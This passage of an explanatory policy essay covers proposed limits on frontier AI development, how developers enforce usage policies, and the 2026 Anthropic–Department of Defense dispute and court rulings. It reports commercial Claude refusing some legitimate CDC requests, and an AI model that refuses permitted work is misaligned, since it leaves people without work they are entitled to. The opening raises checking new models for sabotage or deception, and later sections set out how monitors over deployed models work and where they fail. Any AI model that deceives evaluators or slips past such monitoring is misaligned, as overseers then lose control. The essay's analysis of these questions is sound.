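In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would slow this process for every frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

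The proposed wait would apply where current safeguards are weakest. A developer's researchers can now start using a new model as soon as the developer's own rules allow, often long before customers get it. During the wait, they would have to keep using the older model while evaluators checked the new one for signs of sabotage or deception. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers from using each one for half the time before the next arrived. That would be a considerable sacrifice for a company whose plan depends on AI improving AI.

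Ninety days might still be too short. GPT-2's staged release lasted nine months, and a model that can hide its intentions would be much harder to study. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Axios' *AI leaders beg*, from December 2026, quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to protect themselves from competition. He has a point about mandatory assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The wait would mostly burden the leading companies, since a company that is catching up rarely has a model much stronger than any earlier one. Amodei could also make Anthropic observe the wait now, without a law.

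## Limits on what customers may do with a licensed model

A developer that sells a model can still forbid some uses of it through a usage policy, a list of things customers must agree not to do. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two such limits for the US military. The government responded by trying to stop every federal agency and defense contractor from doing business with the company.

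### From the developer to the final user

Suppose a software company buys access to Claude through a cloud company's catalog and builds a tool for police departments. A detective then uses it to monitor the messages of everyone who went to a protest. Anthropic's public usage policy, as revised in September 2025, forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent, but the detective has probably never seen it.

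The ban applies to the detective through a series of contracts. The cloud company normally requires its customers to accept Anthropic's policy, so the software company accepts it when it signs up. The software company should then put similar limits in its own contract with the police. If it fails to, it has broken its agreement with Anthropic, but the detective has not agreed to the ban.

Enforcing the ban is harder than passing it on. If Anthropic runs the model, its software may flag the detective's requests, but Anthropic may see only that they came from the software company's account. It can ask the company to investigate, or it can suspend the account. A suspension would cut off every police department that uses the tool, including those that follow the rules, so Anthropic would have a reason to hesitate.

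Developers use technical protections as well as contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling largely in Anthropic's favor, describes two of them. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. These protections can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to arrange suitable access.

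A developer is less able to enforce its limits when someone else hosts the model. Since March 2025 the US military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A monitor gives each request a risk score but can't block requests. Anthropic can't see the requests or their scores, and it can't change a model or shut it down after delivering it.

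The limits on Claude Gov's use depended on the customer obeying them. If the military broke them, Anthropic would have to learn of it from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower, and secrecy makes all three less likely to disclose it. Anthropic could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next version.

### Weapons, surveillance and government work

Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly similar public policies on weapons. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans designing or producing them, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans developing, buying or using them. OpenAI also requires customers to get its approval for national security or intelligence work. It banned all "military and warfare" uses until January 2024.

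Both companies set different terms for government customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

### Limits by country and owner

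A developer may also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it sells access to its models, and China isn't on it. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped serving any company that is more than half owned by companies from places where it doesn't sell, such as China, even if the customer operates elsewhere, such as in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

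A rule based on who owns the customer covers foreign subsidiaries that a rule based on the customer's country would miss, but someone has to find out who owns each customer. When a cloud company makes the sale, the developer has to rely on that company to check, and the cloud company may be less selective than the developer, as Microsoft's talks with ByteDance suggest.

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed a much stricter limit when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

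Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Sobhan reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

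Developers usually enforce country limits by checking customers' billing and IP addresses, which reveal little about citizenship. If a government restricts access by citizenship, a developer may therefore be able to comply only by cutting off nearly all its customers, as Anthropic had to do for almost three weeks.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, first used Claude in 2024. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into its work.

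That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In emails to the department, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two bans on different grounds. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. He opposed its use for surveillance because AI makes possible new kinds of spying on Americans that existing law wasn't written to cover. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

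Two events in January 2026 made an agreement harder to reach. On January 3, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role its technology had played. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he did not object to the use. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

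Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would imply that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

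Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. This ban would have covered a defense contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' emails.

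The department made the designation formal on March 3, using two procurement laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here," but they never closed the deal. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* on March 5 that the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement and affected only work done directly under the department's contracts. He offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during a transition, and apologized for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had attacked the department and OpenAI.

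### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the procurement laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The rulings differ partly because the two courts were applying different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
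| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it doesn't work |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions while the case continued. By August the department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence for this. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, denied it a fair process and broken procurement law. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

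In April, the court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

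In September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but thought this was irrelevant because the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

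Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation beside acts such as sabotage, she thought "manipulation" covered only deceptive and subversive conduct, not a contractor openly enforcing limits in its contract. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagree about why the government acted, and Lin has the better evidence. Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic's attitude and ideology when they announced the ban, and Michael's memo justified the designation partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If the department had objected only to the contract, it could have stopped buying Claude.

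For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

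### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on February 27, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists three prohibited military uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

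The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. Its specific limits sound like Anthropic's with one added, but they are narrower than the announcement suggests. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. The department's main policy on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and doesn't ban them.

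OpenAI replies that later rule changes wouldn't loosen the contract, because it refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. The blogger drew337494 quotes this assurance in *Perfectly Transparent* but is unsure about it. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would only preserve the present rules, which Anthropic thought were too weak on AI surveillance.

Critics objected quickly. Within days Altman admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*, and OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more questions about how far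 it would go along with the government. Because the ban covers "intentional" surveillance, it could also still allow an analyst to collect Americans' data while looking for someone else's.

OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the models will run only in the cloud, that OpenAI will operate and update the safety software, and that staff with security clearances will check how the models are used. Anthropic had nothing comparable for Claude Gov.

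| | Anthropic's defense terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military and intelligence uses, with listed exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing them where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No mass surveillance or intentional domestic surveillance |
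| How the developer could detect a breach | Mainly through reports from others | Its own monitoring software and cleared staff |
| How it could respond | Complain, sue or withhold the next version | Also block requests, if its software catches them |

OpenAI's software could detect a request to pick targets for a drone. It would have difficulty assessing a request to sort a million phone records, because it can't easily determine whether they belong to Americans or whether a court approved their collection. Keeping the models off weapons also gives limited protection, because a drone with a data link can send requests to a model in the cloud.

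A breach is therefore easier to detect under OpenAI's agreement, but that agreement also allows the department to do more. Anthropic's wording was clearer but almost impossible for the company to enforce. Combining Anthropic's two bans with OpenAI's monitoring would have protected better against misuse, but the department did not want either company to have a veto.

OpenAI's monitoring, which involves running and updating safety software during military work, gives it more continuing control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling means that this kind of control makes a supplier a security risk regardless of motive, OpenAI might qualify too. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic.

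### Who should decide

The department's best argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on government operations. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic's founders or trustees. If an AI company may rule out lawful operations, so may the companies that supply satellites, chips and fuel, and a government could need their approval to fight a war. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress should change it for everyone, since a ban in one supplier's contract only sends the work to another supplier.

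Commanders also have a practical need to know in advance that their tools will work. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. That was a bad idea, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's executives to discuss an exception. A buyer that can't inspect a model properly also has to trust its maker, and at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

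Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. Drug companies have refused to supply prisons with drugs for executions, although executions are lawful in many US states, and those states have had to find other drugs or methods. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. A developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. If it believes the model will sometimes choose the wrong target, selling the model for that use would be irresponsible.

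These positions leave more room for agreement than the dispute suggests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the department but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Lin ruled against the department but accepted that it may buy elsewhere. If either side may refuse to deal with the other, a company can keep its limits and the military its freedom to act. Hegseth went much further by trying to stop contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic, and neither of the department's arguments justifies that.

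A developer's refusal of a military contract is defensible only while the military can turn to another supplier, as it could when OpenAI was ready to sign on the day of the deadline. If one developer had a far better model than any other, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the democratic argument against refusing would be stronger.

### What the refusal cost

The most Anthropic could have lost directly was $200 million, the ceiling on its two-year agreement, and part of that term had already passed. Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year in February, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, so the whole agreement equaled about five days of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it equaled little more than one day.

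Anthropic may not have lost all of it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but according to the August ruling, the government argued that it had not yet terminated them.

The full ban threatened a far larger loss. Anthropic told the California court that if the ban took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

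When Anthropic asked for an injunction that March, it forecast serious harm to its business, while Amodei wrote that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The company had a reason to predict serious harm in court and to play it down to customers. Both statements can still be true, because the forecast assumed that the government would enforce the whole ban, and Amodei was describing the narrower letter.

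Lin's injunction came less than a month after the ban, so most of the forecast was never tested. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for its losses. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may experience material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

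Any loss from the dispute was too small to stop Anthropic's growth. By the third quarter its sales were running at nearly five times the February rate. They might have grown even faster without the dispute, but Anthropic was short of computing capacity for much of that time, so if a defense contractor left, it could often sell the same capacity to someone else.

Anthropic's refusal was risky even though its sales later grew, because it couldn't have counted on that growth in February. When it refused, it knew Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been more than a fifth of its yearly sales at the time. Anthropic took that risk to keep two limits it had no technical means of enforcing, although it might also have lost employees and customers who cared about those limits if it had given them up.

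The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Lin's ruling cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Anthropic also committed substantial resources to help secure critical software, free of charge to national security customers.
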